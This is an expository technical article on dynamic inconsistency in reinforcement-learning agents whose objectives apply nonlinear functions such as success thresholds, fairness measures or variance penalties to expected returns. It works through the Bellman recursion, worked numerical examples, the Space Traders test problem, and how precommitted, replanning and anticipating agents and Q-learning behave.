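# Dynamic inconsistency in agents that optimise nonlinear functions of expected return

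## Expected return, the Bellman recursion and functions placed outside the expectation

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn to act from numerical rewards, the standard agent maximises its expected return, which is the average total reward it collects over all possible outcomes. Some agents instead maximise a nonlinear function of one or more expected returns, because their designers want, for instance, a minimum success rate or an even split of benefits between users. Such an agent can choose the plan that scores best at the start, follow it without mistakes, and then rank a different plan first when it applies the same measure a few steps later. This is called dynamic inconsistency, and it can occur without any change in the agent's goals or any event that the plan did not allow for.

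### States, policies and returns

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) defines an environment as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a probability distribution over starting states. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Such a policy is stationary because it depends only on the current state, whereas a history-dependent policy may also depend on what happened earlier. A reward function assigns a number to every transition, which is a triple of state, action and next state.

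One run of a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The return of that run is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in order, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expected return J(π) is the average of G over all the runs that π could produce, each weighted by its probability.

A delivery drone receives a reward of −1 for the fuel it uses to leave the depot. After it leaves, the air is calm with probability 0.6 or windy with probability 0.4, and the drone flies either straight to the customer or by a detour. In calm air the direct route earns 10 and the detour 8. In wind the detour earns 6, while the direct route earns 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the policy "direct if calm, detour if windy" has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 in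 calm air and −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4 in wind. Its expected return is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4.4 = 6.56.

### The Bellman recursion

With two kinds of weather one can list every run. In a longer problem the number of runs grows exponentially, and nobody can list them. The Bellman recursion, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, gets round this. Write V(s) for the expected return of a fixed policy from state s onward. The return from any moment equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the moment after. Taking expectations on both sides gives

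V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ],

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and the expectation runs over the policy's action in s and the environment's response to it. For the highest value that any policy can reach, the recursion becomes

Vmax(s) = max over actions a of E[ r + γVmax(s′) ],

with the expectation now conditional on taking a in s.

The derivation uses two facts. First, the expectation of conditional expectations is the overall expectation, so the conditional expectation V(s′) can replace all the separate runs that pass through s′. Second, V(s′) has a positive weight in the sum for V(s) whenever s′ has a positive probability, so increasing V(s′) raises V(s) by a fixed fraction of that increase, whatever happens on the other branches.

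The drone can therefore choose its action for each kind of weather separately. In calm air, 10 beats 8. In wind, the sure 6 beats 0.3 × 10 = 3. At the depot, the value is −1 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6), which is 6.56 again. The choice in wind never depends on how well calm days go. Working backwards like this is called dynamic programming. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) remark that much of the history of reward functions has to do with how well they suit dynamic programming, and rather little with what goals they can express.

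### Dynamic consistency

Suppose the agent solves its problem again at each time step, starting from its current state. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* describes this as a sequence of optimisation problems, one per time step, each of which yields decision rules for all the remaining steps. The agent's objective is dynamically consistent if a plan that is optimal at the start is still optimal at every later state the agent reaches.

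Ordinary expected return passes this test. Suppose a plan maximises J and reaches state s at step t with positive probability p. If another way of continuing from s had an expected return higher by d, switching to it at that point alone would raise J by p × γᵗ × d. The plan already maximises J, so no such continuation exists.

Whether a plan is still best at a later state depends on the measure used to judge it there. In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) study risk measures, which are functions that score a whole distribution of costs. They show that, under mild conditions, if no other policy uniformly beats a given policy, one can construct later-stage measures under which that policy is consistent. Consistency is therefore easy to satisfy if the later measures can be chosen to fit the plan. For an agent with a single fixed objective,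 the natural rule is stricter. The agent applies the same objective again, with the expectation now taken from the state it has reached. In this section, an agent is dynamically inconsistent if its original plan is no longer best under that rule.

### Inside or outside the expectation

An objective can apply a nonlinear function f either inside or outside the expectation. An inner nonlinear objective, E[f(G)], applies f to the return G of each run and then averages the results. An outer nonlinear objective, f(E[G]), averages the returns first and then applies f. It can also be written f(J), where J = E[G]. The order would make no difference if f were linear.

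Moving a nonlinear function f from inside the expectation to outside it can reverse the ranking of two options. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates risk aversion with a choice between a sure return of 5 and a gamble that returns 11 or 0 with equal probability. If f is the square root and is applied inside the expectation, the sure option scores √5, about 2.24, and the gamble scores half of √11, about 1.66, so the sure option ranks higher. If f is applied outside the expectation, the sure option still scores 2.24, but the gamble scores √5.5, about 2.35, and ranks higher.

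That second ranking is the same as the ranking by expected return, 5.5 against 5, because with a single return, a strictly increasing function placed outside the expectation changes the scores but not their order. An agent that maximises √J therefore makes the same choices as one that maximises J, and is just as consistent. An outer function of one return makes a difference only if it is flat somewhere, as a pass mark is, or decreasing somewhere.

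This protection disappears when there are several returns. Suppose a service has two users and f is the minimum of their returns. One policy flips a fair coin to decide which user gets 10 and gives the other nothing. Another policy gives each user 4 for certain. The coin policy has expected returns of (5, 5), so it scores 5 when the minimum is taken outside the expectation, which is higher than the certain policy's 4. When the minimum is taken inside the expectation, the coin policy scores 0 because one user always gets nothing, so the certain policy ranks higher.

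The right choice between the two depends on what the score is for. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, call the outer version "scalarised expected returns" and the inner one "expected scalarised returns", the usual names in work on agents with several rewards. The outer version fits a policy that runs many times for someone affected by the average result, such as a company that processes large numbers of videos a day and monitors its mean power use and delay. The inner version fits a single run whose own outcome matters more than the average, such as a medical treatment that a patient goes through once.

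A single problem may call for both an inner function, applied inside the expectation, and an outer function, applied outside it. In one example, a firm assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances over a 30-day schedule. Long-run damage depends on each worker's average dose over many months, which calls for an outer function. Damage from one month's total dose calls for an inner function. A heavy dose on a single day also does harm, so a third nonlinear function applies to each day's reward. This daily function adds no new difficulty for the Bellman recursion, because a nonlinear function of a single day's reward is itself a reward.

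### Objectives over several expected returns

An outer objective has the general form f(J₁, …, Jₖ), where each Jᵢ is the expected return under its own reward function.

The simplest example of a function placed outside the expectation is a minimum success rate. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) uses a small test problem called Space Traders, in which a ship must deliver goods to another planet and return with the payment as fast as possible, with a success probability of at least 0.88. Of the nine deterministic policies, the safest always succeeds and takes 22 units of time, while the fastest that meets the threshold succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes 14.5 on average. The threshold has to be applied after taking the expectation, because a single voyage either succeeds or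 fails.

Fairness between users is another reason to place a function outside the expectation. Ding and colleagues mention the Nash social welfare function, which multiplies the users' returns, and the generalised Gini index, which gives more weight to the worst-off users. According to *AETDICE* (2026), outer functions in this field are typically concave, so they favour a balance between the objectives over a high score on one.

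A limit on variance leads to the same family, because the variance of the return, E[G²] − (E[G])², contains the square of an expectation.

Rewarding broad exploration requires the occupancy measure, which gives the expected number of times the policy makes each transition, with later visits discounted. A designer can encourage an agent to see as much of its environment as possible by rewarding the entropy of this measure, which is high when visits are spread evenly. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) lists this "pure exploration" among its examples. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) adds the example of imitating an expert, where the objective penalises the squared distance between the agent's occupancy measure and the expert's.

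These last objectives also have the form f(J₁, …, Jₖ). An expected return is the sum, over all transitions, of each transition's occupancy times its reward. If every transition has its own reward function, equal to 1 on that transition and 0 elsewhere, the vector of expected returns is the occupancy measure, so any function of the occupancy measure is a function of expected returns. This vector is very long, with one entry for every combination of state, action and next state.

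A designer usually cannot avoid these problems by replacing the nonlinear objective with a single equivalent reward function. Skalse and Abate ask when a single reward, dependent only on the current state and action, can rank all policies exactly as an objective over J₁, …, Jₖ does. They prove that if any such reward exists, then some fixed weighted sum of the original rewards also works. It follows that no such reward can represent maximising the smallest Jᵢ, except in degenerate cases such as when the same Jᵢ is smallest under every policy. Nor, again outside degenerate cases, can one represent maximising J₂ subject to a floor on J₁. These objectives therefore have to stay nonlinear, and *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020) points out that the Bellman recursion fails for nonlinear objectives of this general kind.

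### What an outer function can express

A single reward per transition can express only a narrow range of objectives. Subramani and colleagues show that even an arbitrary function of whole trajectories cannot express every objective. They compare 17 formalisms for specifying objectives and determine, for each of the 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can express the second. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can.

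In the case relevant here, the start state has two actions, A and B, each leading to its own final state, so only two trajectories are possible. Action A earns 1 and action B earns 0, so J equals the probability of choosing A. The outer function f(J) is 1 if J is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Any policy that chooses A with probability at least 0.5 therefore maximises the objective.

Suppose averaging some function g of single trajectories gave the same ranking. Always choosing A passes and always choosing B fails, so g(A) must exceed g(B). Choosing between them with a fair coin also passes, so it ties with always choosing A. Hence g(A) = ½g(A) + ½g(B), which implies g(A) = g(B), a contradiction. More generally, the average of g is linear in the probability of A, so it cannot rise between 0 and 0.5 and then stay constant up to 1. This preference also violates the independence axiom of expected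 utility theory, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them. Here A is preferred to B, but mixing each of them half and half with A produces a tie.

Conversely, outer objectives with enough reward functions can express everything that functions of trajectories can. It is unclear how much this result matters in practice, because it may require one reward function per transition, and Subramani and colleagues concede that specifying and optimising so many may be infeasible. The pass-mark example doesn't have this problem because it needs only one reward function.

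Both results cover only stationary policies. The pass-mark result carries over to history-dependent policies, because if no function of trajectories can produce a given ranking of the stationary policies, none can produce it when more policies are included. The result in the other direction does not carry over. It relies on two stationary policies with the same occupancy measure also having the same distribution of trajectories, which can fail for policies with memory. Consider an environment with one state and two actions. One policy tosses a coin at every step to choose an action, while the other tosses it once and repeats the chosen action for ever, which requires remembering the first toss. Each action has the same occupancy under both policies, so every outer objective ranks them equal, but a function of trajectories that gives 1 to runs without a switch and 0 to the rest ranks the second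 policy higher. Subramani and colleagues note the problem and give a table of comparisons for history-dependent policies, with many entries still blank.

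## Why the recursion fails

In the Bellman recursion, a better continuation in one branch raises the total by a fixed fraction of the improvement, whatever happens in the other branches. Applying a nonlinear function outside the expectation can make the increase depend on the other branches, even when there is only one chance event.

### One chance event

Suppose a chance event sends the agent down one branch with probability p and down another with probability 1 − p. The continuation has an expected return of x in the first branch and y in the second. At the start the expected return is px + (1 − p)y, so the objective is

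f(px + (1 − p)y).

By the chain rule, a small increase in x raises this by

p × f′(px + (1 − p)y)

per unit, where f′ is the slope of f. This is the slope at the total, and the total includes y. So the worth of a better result in the first branch depends on what the plan would have earned in the second, even after the agent has entered the first branch and can no longer reach the other.

An inner function does not link the branches in this way. If x and y are the certain returns of the two branches, the inner objective is pf(x) + (1 − p)f(y). A small increase in x raises it by p × f′(x) per unit, which does not depend on y.

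Ni, Si and Zhang (2020), in *Handle Time-Inconsistent Optimal Control via Fictitious Game*, attribute the failure to the lack of a nonlinear version of the tower property, the rule for conditional expectations behind the Bellman recursion. Suppose an agent values the square of its expected return, f(J) = J², and faces two equally likely branches with expected returns of 0 and 10. The overall expected return is 5, so f(J) is 25, but squaring each branch's expected return and then averaging gives 50. An agent that applies f to each branch before averaging is therefore maximising something other than f(J). Possamaï and Rossato (2025) note in *Variance strikes back* that when an agent values a nonlinear function of an expected outcome, the best action can depend on when the agent makes the decision.

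### Evaluating a fixed policy

None of this affects the calculation of J. For a fixed policy, f is applied only after the expectations are known, and V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)] holds for each return separately. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that a policy's multi-objective value differs from its single-objective value only in being a vector.

Even the variance of the return has a recursion of this kind. Write M(s) for the expected square of the return from s. The return is r + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next state, so squaring it and taking expectations gives

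M(s) = E[ r² + 2γrV(s′) + γ²M(s′) ].

One backward pass through the states yields both V and M, and M − V² is the variance.

The trouble starts when the backward pass also has to choose. At each state the maximising step keeps one continuation and throws the others away, before anyone knows the total at which the slope of f applies. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, separate the two tasks and show how much narrower the second is. In undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps, dynamic programming can evaluate every moment of the return, but it can exactly optimise only the generalised means,

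(1/λ) log E[exp(λG)],

with the ordinary expected return as the limit when λ goes to 0. The exponential survives because exp(λ(g + G′)) equals exp(λg) × exp(λG′). Rewards g that the agent has already received multiply the score of every option by the same positive number, so they cannot change the order. Tracking the whole distribution of returns at each state, as some newer algorithms do, does not enlarge this family.

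### When the ranking changes

For an outer objective, consistency requires that the agent rank two continuations x and x′ in the same order at the later state as at the start. That means f(x) ≥ f(x′) exactly when

f(px + (1 − p)y) ≥ f(px′ + (1 − p)y),

for every y and every positive p. This is the independence axiom applied to expected returns. If x and x′ tie, their mixtures with y must tie as well, which forces the sets of tied vectors to be flat and parallel. A continuous f therefore meets the condition only if it is a strictly increasing function of some fixed weighted sum of the returns. Any other continuous f will fail in some environment, though not in all of them. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) gives the corresponding statement for measures of a whole return distribution: if mixing can disturb a tie, there is some decision problem in which choosing the best-looking action at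 each state is not optimal.

With a single return, every strictly increasing f passes. An example from language-model training is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a prompt passes an automatic check. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Its slope, k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, is positive whenever p is below 1, so for one prompt the policy that maximises p also maximises pass@k. Similarly, for any one prompt, the pass@k gradient is a nonnegative multiple of the single-attempt gradient (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026, *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*).

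They find a conflict only across prompts, because all prompts share one set of model parameters and the slope of f gives hard prompts more weight. With k = 4, a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time gets a weight of about 2.9, and one it solves 90% of the time gets 0.004. If improving the hard prompts damages the easy ones, training on pass@k can lower the success rate of single attempts. This isn't dynamic inconsistency, because the average over prompts lies outside f. A model that could adjust its answers to each prompt separately would therefore make the same choices before and after seeing the prompt.

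Developers often add a penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that pass@k training with such a penalty gives exactly the same policy as ordinary training with a penalty strength adjusted for each prompt. The adjustment depends on the slope of pass@k at the optimal success probability, so one has to solve for that probability first.

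A function that falls everywhere is also consistent, since the agent minimises its return, but a function that rises and then falls is not. Suppose a supplier has a contract to deliver an average of 5 tonnes a day, and its score is minus the squared difference between its average delivery and 5. On half of all days it delivers 10 tonnes regardless of its choices. On the other days it can deliver 0 or 5. At the start, 0 is the better plan because it brings the average to 5, while delivering 5 would bring the average to 7.5 and the score to −6.25. When one of these other days arrives and the supplier applies the same score to that day alone, 0 scores −25 and 5 scores 0, so it delivers 5.

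Flat stretches of f cause a milder problem. Let f be 1 if the probability of success is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and let two branches be equally likely. If the second branch always succeeds, the agent can give up in the first and still have a 0.5 probability of success, so at the start giving up ties for the best score. Once the agent is in the first branch, giving up scores 0 and trying scores 1. The agent can avoid this inconsistency by always breaking ties in favour of the higher J, because a plan that maximises J from every state also maximises any non-decreasing function of J from every state.

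A tie can also appear later on. Suppose the second branch succeeds with probability 0.6, and the first offers a choice between 0.4 and nothing. The plan made at the start must include the 0.4 option to bring the overall probability to exactly 0.5. Once the agent is in the first branch, both options fall short of 0.5, so both score 0. The original plan is still among the best, but an agent that replans has no reason to stick to it, and if it picks the other option, the overall probability drops to 0.3.

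When f takes several returns, it can increase in each of them and still reverse a ranking. Suppose an agent serves two users, f is the Nash social welfare function J₁ × J₂, and there are two equally likely branches. In the first branch, the agent can choose returns of (0, 10) or (4, 4) for the users. In the second, they get (10, 0). At the start, choosing (0, 10) gives expected returns of (5, 5) and a score of 25, while choosing (4, 4) gives (7, 2) and a score of 14. On arrival in the first branch, (0, 10) scores 0 and (4, 4) scores 16. The slope of J₁ × J₂ is J₂ with respect to the first user's return and J₁ with respect to the second's. The rate at which the agent should trade one user's benefit against the other's therefore depends on both expected returns, and the second branch has half the weight in each.

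An objective can also add an inner function to an outer one. Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, study the form E[F(X)] + G(E[X]), where X is the final outcome. Investors who dislike variance have an objective like this, because

E[X] − c × Var(X) = E[X − cX²] + c(E[X])².

The mean-variance objective E[X] − c Var(X) is the sum of E[X − cX²] and c(E[X])². Either term could be optimised consistently by itself, since the first is an ordinary expectation and the second ranks positive expected outcomes just as E[X] does. Their sum, however, is a nonlinear function of two expectations, and the plan that maximises it at the start may not be the best choice later. Let c be 0.2, and suppose that one of two equally likely branches pays nothing while the other offers a choice between a certain 10 and a certain 6. At the start, the plan to take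 10 has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores 0. The plan to take 6 has a mean of 3 and a variance of 9, so it scores 1.2. The investor therefore plans to take 6, because taking 10 would widen the gap between the branches. Once the investor reaches the branch that pays, neither option has any variance, so the investor prefers 10.

The inconsistency here comes from nonlinear dependence on an expectation, not from impatience or a change of taste, and it arises even when discounting is exponential. *Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026) lists non-exponential discounting and preference parameters that vary with the state, such as risk aversion that depends on wealth, as separate sources of inconsistency.

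### A success threshold for the whole plan

*Scalable Planning Under Uncertainty* (Bryce, 2007) works through a case with two returns, cost and probability of success. The first action costs 1 and leads to an unlikely branch with probability 0.2 or a likely branch with probability 0.8. In the unlikely branch, a thorough sub-plan costs 50 and always succeeds, while a quick one costs 10 and succeeds half the time. In the likely branch, the agent can try, which costs 30 and succeeds with probability 0.75, or give up, which costs nothing and never succeeds.

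| Rarer branch | Commoner branch | Expected cost | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| thorough | try | 1 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 35 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8 |
| quick | try | 1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 27 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7 |
| thorough | give up | 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| quick | give up | 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |

The agent wants the cheapest plan that succeeds with probability at least 0.6. At the start, that plan is "quick, try", which costs 27 and succeeds with probability 0.7.

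Suppose the agent reaches the less likely branch and applies the same objective again. The quick sub-plan succeeds with probability 0.5, which is below 0.6, so the agent rejects it and chooses the thorough one at a cost of 50. In the more likely branch the agent still tries, because trying succeeds with probability 0.75 and giving up falls below the threshold. An agent that re-evaluates therefore follows "thorough, try", at an expected cost of 35. This is 8 more than the expected cost with the quick sub-plan, and it raises the success probability from 0.7 to 0.8, although exceeding 0.6 does not improve the objective.

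The right choice in the rarer branch also depends on the more common branch. Suppose the costs and probabilities in the rarer branch stayed the same, but trying in the more common branch succeeded with probability 0.55 instead of 0.75. The quick sub-plan would then bring the total to only 0.54, so the start plan would have to use the thorough one, for a total of 0.64.

Re-evaluation can also make the agent less cautious in some branches. With a threshold of 0.15, the best plan at the start is "thorough, give up", at a cost of 11. Once the agent reaches a branch, it reverses its choice. In the less common branch, the quick sub-plan now passes the threshold at a lower cost, and in the more common branch, giving up fails it. The average cost is then 27. With a threshold of 0.4, "quick, try" is best at the start and stays best in both branches, so whether the same objective is consistent in the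 same environment can depend on the threshold alone.

Bryce attributes the difficulty to the threshold being a condition on the entire plan. If the agent could make no observations, there would be only one branch, with probability 1, and the problem would go away. With several branches, he replaces the single best value at each state with the set of sub-plans that no other sub-plan beats on both cost and success. The agent combines the branches' sets in all possible ways at the preceding state, and applies the threshold only at the start state, to the finished list. This restores a recursion, because a sub-plan that is worse on both counts can never be part of a better plan, whatever the other branches contain. However, the sets can become very large, since two surviving options in each of n branches give up to 2ⁿ combinations.

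Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati, in *Model-Lite Planning*, use the same four plans for almost the opposite purpose. They keep the options open during execution as well, so that users can change their minds, for instance by giving up after landing in the more common branch. For an agent with a fixed threshold, that freedom makes the reversal possible.

Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel, in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, give a second example, this time with a loss of return. Their agent maximises its expected return subject to at least a 0.5 probability that the return is positive. The best deterministic plan reaches one state with probability 0.2 and gambles there, winning 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise losing 1. It reaches another state with probability 0.8 and acts so that the return is positive with probability 0.6. Overall, the probability of a positive return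 is 0.52 and the expected return is 1.12. If the agent applies the constraint in each state separately, the gamble violates it, and switching to a safer action lowers the expected return to 0.92. Defourny and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the best action in a state depends on the probability of reaching it, which a backward recursion has not yet computed when it chooses the action.

### Three evaluations at a later state

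So far, re-evaluation has looked only at the future. One might hope to repair it by having the agent remember more. Suppose that after t steps the agent has followed a history that had probability p at the start, and has collected discounted rewards g. Let v be the expected return of the continuation it is considering, and let c be what all the other possible histories contribute to the plan's expected return. There are three natural ways to score the continuation:

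- the future only: f(v)
- past rewards plus the future: f(g + γᵗv)
- the whole plan, with the branches not taken: f(c + p(g + γᵗv))

The last expression is the score that the plan had at the start. If another continuation scored higher by this measure, the agent could have included it in the original plan, so the original plan would not have been the best. This assumes that the agent can choose differently after different histories, which can require memory. The whole-plan evaluation therefore always agrees with the evaluation at the start. For the other two, agreement depends on f and on the environment.

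In the rarer branch of Bryce's example, the three evaluations give the following results.

| Evaluation | Quick sub-plan | Thorough sub-plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future only | cost 10, success 0.5 | cost 50, success 1 | thorough |
| Past plus future | cost 11, success 0.5 | cost 51, success 1 | thorough |
| Whole plan | cost 27, success 0.7 | cost 35, success 0.8 | quick |

Remembering the past adds 1 to both costs and changes nothing else. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use this example and their own Space Traders problem to argue against what had been the usual remedy in their field. That remedy, which *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) also describes, was to choose actions based on the rewards so far as well as the current state. It fails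 because the sum of past rewards describes only the branch the agent has followed, while the threshold applies to all the branches together.

The flaw was easy to miss because, as Vamplew and colleagues observe, most of the standard test problems were deterministic. Without chance events or random choices, the history has probability 1 and no other histories contribute, so p = 1 and c = 0. The second formula is then identical to the third.

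Past rewards are also sufficient for an inner objective, because the other histories contribute a separate term outside f that is the same for every continuation and so cannot affect the choice. But the agent must count those past rewards. In the earlier choice between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing, with the square root inside the expectation and no discounting, an agent that looks only at the future prefers the sure 5. If it has already collected 16, the sure option scores √21, about 4.583, and the gamble scores half of √27 + √16, about 4.598. The gamble is now better, and the agent would have chosen it if it had planned before the 16 arrived.

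*Equilibrium control theory for Kihlstrom–Mirman preferences in continuous time* (De Gennaro Aquino, Desmettre and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that leave out the past in this way. The agents' objective is dynamically inconsistent even though the nonlinear function is inside the expectation, and the paper's equations include an extra variable for the utility already accumulated.

Expected shortfall, the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes, is not an ordinary expected utility, but it becomes one once the agent fixes a cut-off for what counts as a bad outcome. *Distributional Deep Hedging* describes a procedure in which an investor optimises the cut-off once, outside the recursion, then holds it fixed and runs the recursion on a state that includes current wealth. The fixed cut-off provides the information the agent needs about the branches it did not take. An agent that instead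 improves expected shortfall separately at each state does not maximise the original objective, or in general any objective one could write down.

Defourny and colleagues object that whole-plan evaluation looks paradoxical, because an agent that knows which state it is in would let its choice depend on events that now have probability zero. The strength of this objection depends on what the average in the objective represents. If a company runs Bryce's plan a thousand times, about 800 runs go down the more common branch and 200 don't, and the successes in both groups count towards the same 0.6. The branches not taken in one run therefore occur in other runs. If the plan runs only once, no other runs can make up for a failure, and the agent needs some other reason to care about the average.

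## Three ways to act on the same objective

An agent with a dynamically inconsistent objective can respond in three ways when its original plan stops looking best. A precommitted agent chooses the plan that scores best at the start and carries it out without re-evaluating. A replanning agent re-evaluates at every state and takes the first action of whatever plan then looks best, without foreseeing that it will do the same at the next state. An anticipating agent also re-evaluates at every state, but it predicts its later choices and plans around them. Economists call the replanning agent naive and the anticipating agent sophisticated.

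All three can behave differently even when they have the same objective and the same knowledge of the environment. Space Traders, a test problem from Vamplew and colleagues, is small enough that we can work out by hand what each one does.

### The Space Traders problem

A ship starts at planet A, delivers goods to planet B and returns to A with the payment. On each leg it can fly direct, take an indirect route or teleport. A failure on either leg ends the voyage.

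| Leg | Action | Probability of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | indirect | 1 | 12 | – | 12 |
| A to B | direct | 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| A to B | teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | indirect | 1 | 10 | – | 10 |
| B to A | direct | 0.9 | 8 | 7 | 7.9 |
| B to A | teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each mean time is the average of the times for success and failure, weighted by their probabilities. For the direct route from A, for example, the mean is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5.

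The problem has two reward functions. The first is 1 when the ship gets back to A with the payment and 0 otherwise, and the second is minus the time spent. There is no discounting, so the expected returns of a plan are its probability of success and minus its mean time. The agent's objective is to minimise mean time among plans that succeed with probability at least 0.88.

Suppose the outward leg succeeds with probability p₁ and takes t₁ on average, and the return leg succeeds with probability p₂ and takes t₂ on average. The voyage then succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂. Its mean time is t₁ + p₁ × t₂, because the ship flies the return leg only if it survives the outward one. With three actions on each leg, there are nine deterministic plans.

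| From A | From B | Probability of success | Mean time | At least 0.88? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| indirect | indirect | 1 | 22 | yes |
| indirect | direct | 0.9 | 19.9 | yes |
| indirect | teleport | 0.85 | 12 | no |
| direct | indirect | 0.9 | 14.5 | yes |
| direct | direct | 0.81 | 12.61 | no |
| direct | teleport | 0.765 | 5.5 | no |
| teleport | indirect | 0.85 | 8.5 | no |
| teleport | direct | 0.765 | 6.715 | no |
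| teleport | teleport | 0.7225 | 0 | no |

An agent that randomises between plans can meet the target in less time than any of these nine, but the three agents differ even when they must choose one of the nine.

### What each agent does

The precommitted agent compares all nine plans at A. Three of them meet the target, and the fastest is "direct, indirect". This plan succeeds with probability 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and takes 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5 on average, so its expected returns are (0.9, −14.5). The agent flies direct to B and, if it arrives, takes the indirect route home.

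The replanning agent makes the same comparison at A and also takes the direct route. If it reaches B, it applies the objective again to the rest of the voyage. Teleporting from B succeeds with probability 0.85, which is too low. The direct route succeeds with probability 0.9, which is high enough. It takes 7.9 on average and the indirect route takes 10, so the agent flies direct. Over the whole voyage it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and takes 5.5 + 0.9 × 7.9 = 12.61 on average, for expected returns of (0.81, −12.61).

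Each leg meets the threshold by itself, but the whole voyage does not. Out of 1,000 voyages, about 900 reach B and about 810 get home, below the target of 880.

The anticipating agent starts from the choice at B. It predicts that it will fly direct from there, for the reasons that move the replanning agent. This leaves three plans to compare at A:

- indirect, direct: success 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, time 12 + 7.9 = 19.9
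- direct, direct: success 0.81, time 12.61
- teleport, direct: success 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, time 0.85 × 7.9 = 6.715

Only "indirect, direct" meets the target, so the agent chooses it and gets (0.9, −19.9). This plan is just as safe as the precommitted agent's but takes 5.4 longer (37%). The anticipating agent also ranks "direct, indirect" higher at A, but it can't carry out that plan, because if it took the direct route out, it would not take the indirect route home.

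The precommitted agent necessarily does best when judged from the start. The anticipating agent comes second because it meets the target, and the replanning agent comes last even though it is the fastest of the three. The differences depend on the threshold. In each cell below, the numbers in brackets are the probability of success and the mean time.

| Required success rate | Precommitted | Replanning | Anticipating |
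|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | indirect, indirect (1; 22) | the same | the same |
| above 0.85, up to 0.9 | direct, indirect (0.9; 14.5) | direct, direct (0.81; 12.61) | indirect, direct (0.9; 19.9) |
| above 0.765, up to 0.85 | teleport, indirect (0.85; 8.5) | teleport, teleport (0.7225; 0) | indirect, teleport (0.85; 12) |
| above 0.7225, up to 0.765 | direct, teleport (0.765; 5.5) | the same | the same |
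| up to 0.7225 | teleport, teleport (0.7225; 0) | the same | the same |

A designer who tested the ship with a required rate of 0.75 would see no difference between the agents. With a required rate of 0.8, the replanning agent would save all its time by teleporting twice and miss the target by nearly 8 percentage points.

### Why Q-learning behaves like the anticipating agent

Q-learning is a method for learning from experience without knowing the transition probabilities. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step it moves this estimate a small fraction of the way towards

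r + γQ(s′, a*),

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the next state, and a* is the action that currently looks best there. In the multi-objective version, Q(s, a) is a vector with one entry per reward function, and the agent finds a* by applying the objective to the vectors. The version that Vamplew and colleagues examined first adds the expected rewards of the steps already taken, so that the agent judges the past and the future together.

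At B this addition makes no difference. The expected success reward from the outward leg is 0 for every route, and the expected time already spent is the same for all three ways home. The direct route therefore wins, and the update carries its vector, (0.9, −7.9), back to A. The estimates at A approach these values:

- indirect: (0, −12) + (0.9, −7.9) = (0.9, −19.9)
- direct: (0, −5.5) + 0.9 × (0.9, −7.9) = (0.81, −12.61)
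- teleport: (0, 0) + 0.85 × (0.9, −7.9) = (0.765, −6.715)

These are the three plans that the anticipating agent compares, and indirect again scores highest. Q-learning cannot select the plan "direct, indirect" because no entry at A represents it. Q-learning has no explicit model of the agent's later choices, but its update rule has the same effect because it values each action by what the agent will actually do at the next state.

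### The experiments of Ding and colleagues

Ding and colleagues tested this prediction and tried three remedies. They gave each method 20 independent runs of 20,000 voyages and recorded the plan the agent ranked first at the end of each run. They did this with a constant learning rate, so that each update moved an estimate 1% of the way towards the new result, and again with a rate that fell steadily from 1% to zero. They also tried the remedies on altered versions of the problem. The table gives the number of runs out of 20 that ended with the best deterministic plan.

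| Method | Constant rate | Falling rate | Altered problem, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Q-learning | 1 | 0 | – |
| Redesigned rewards | 10 | 20 | 0 (extra state) |
| Global statistics | 15 | 20 | 0 (times swapped) |
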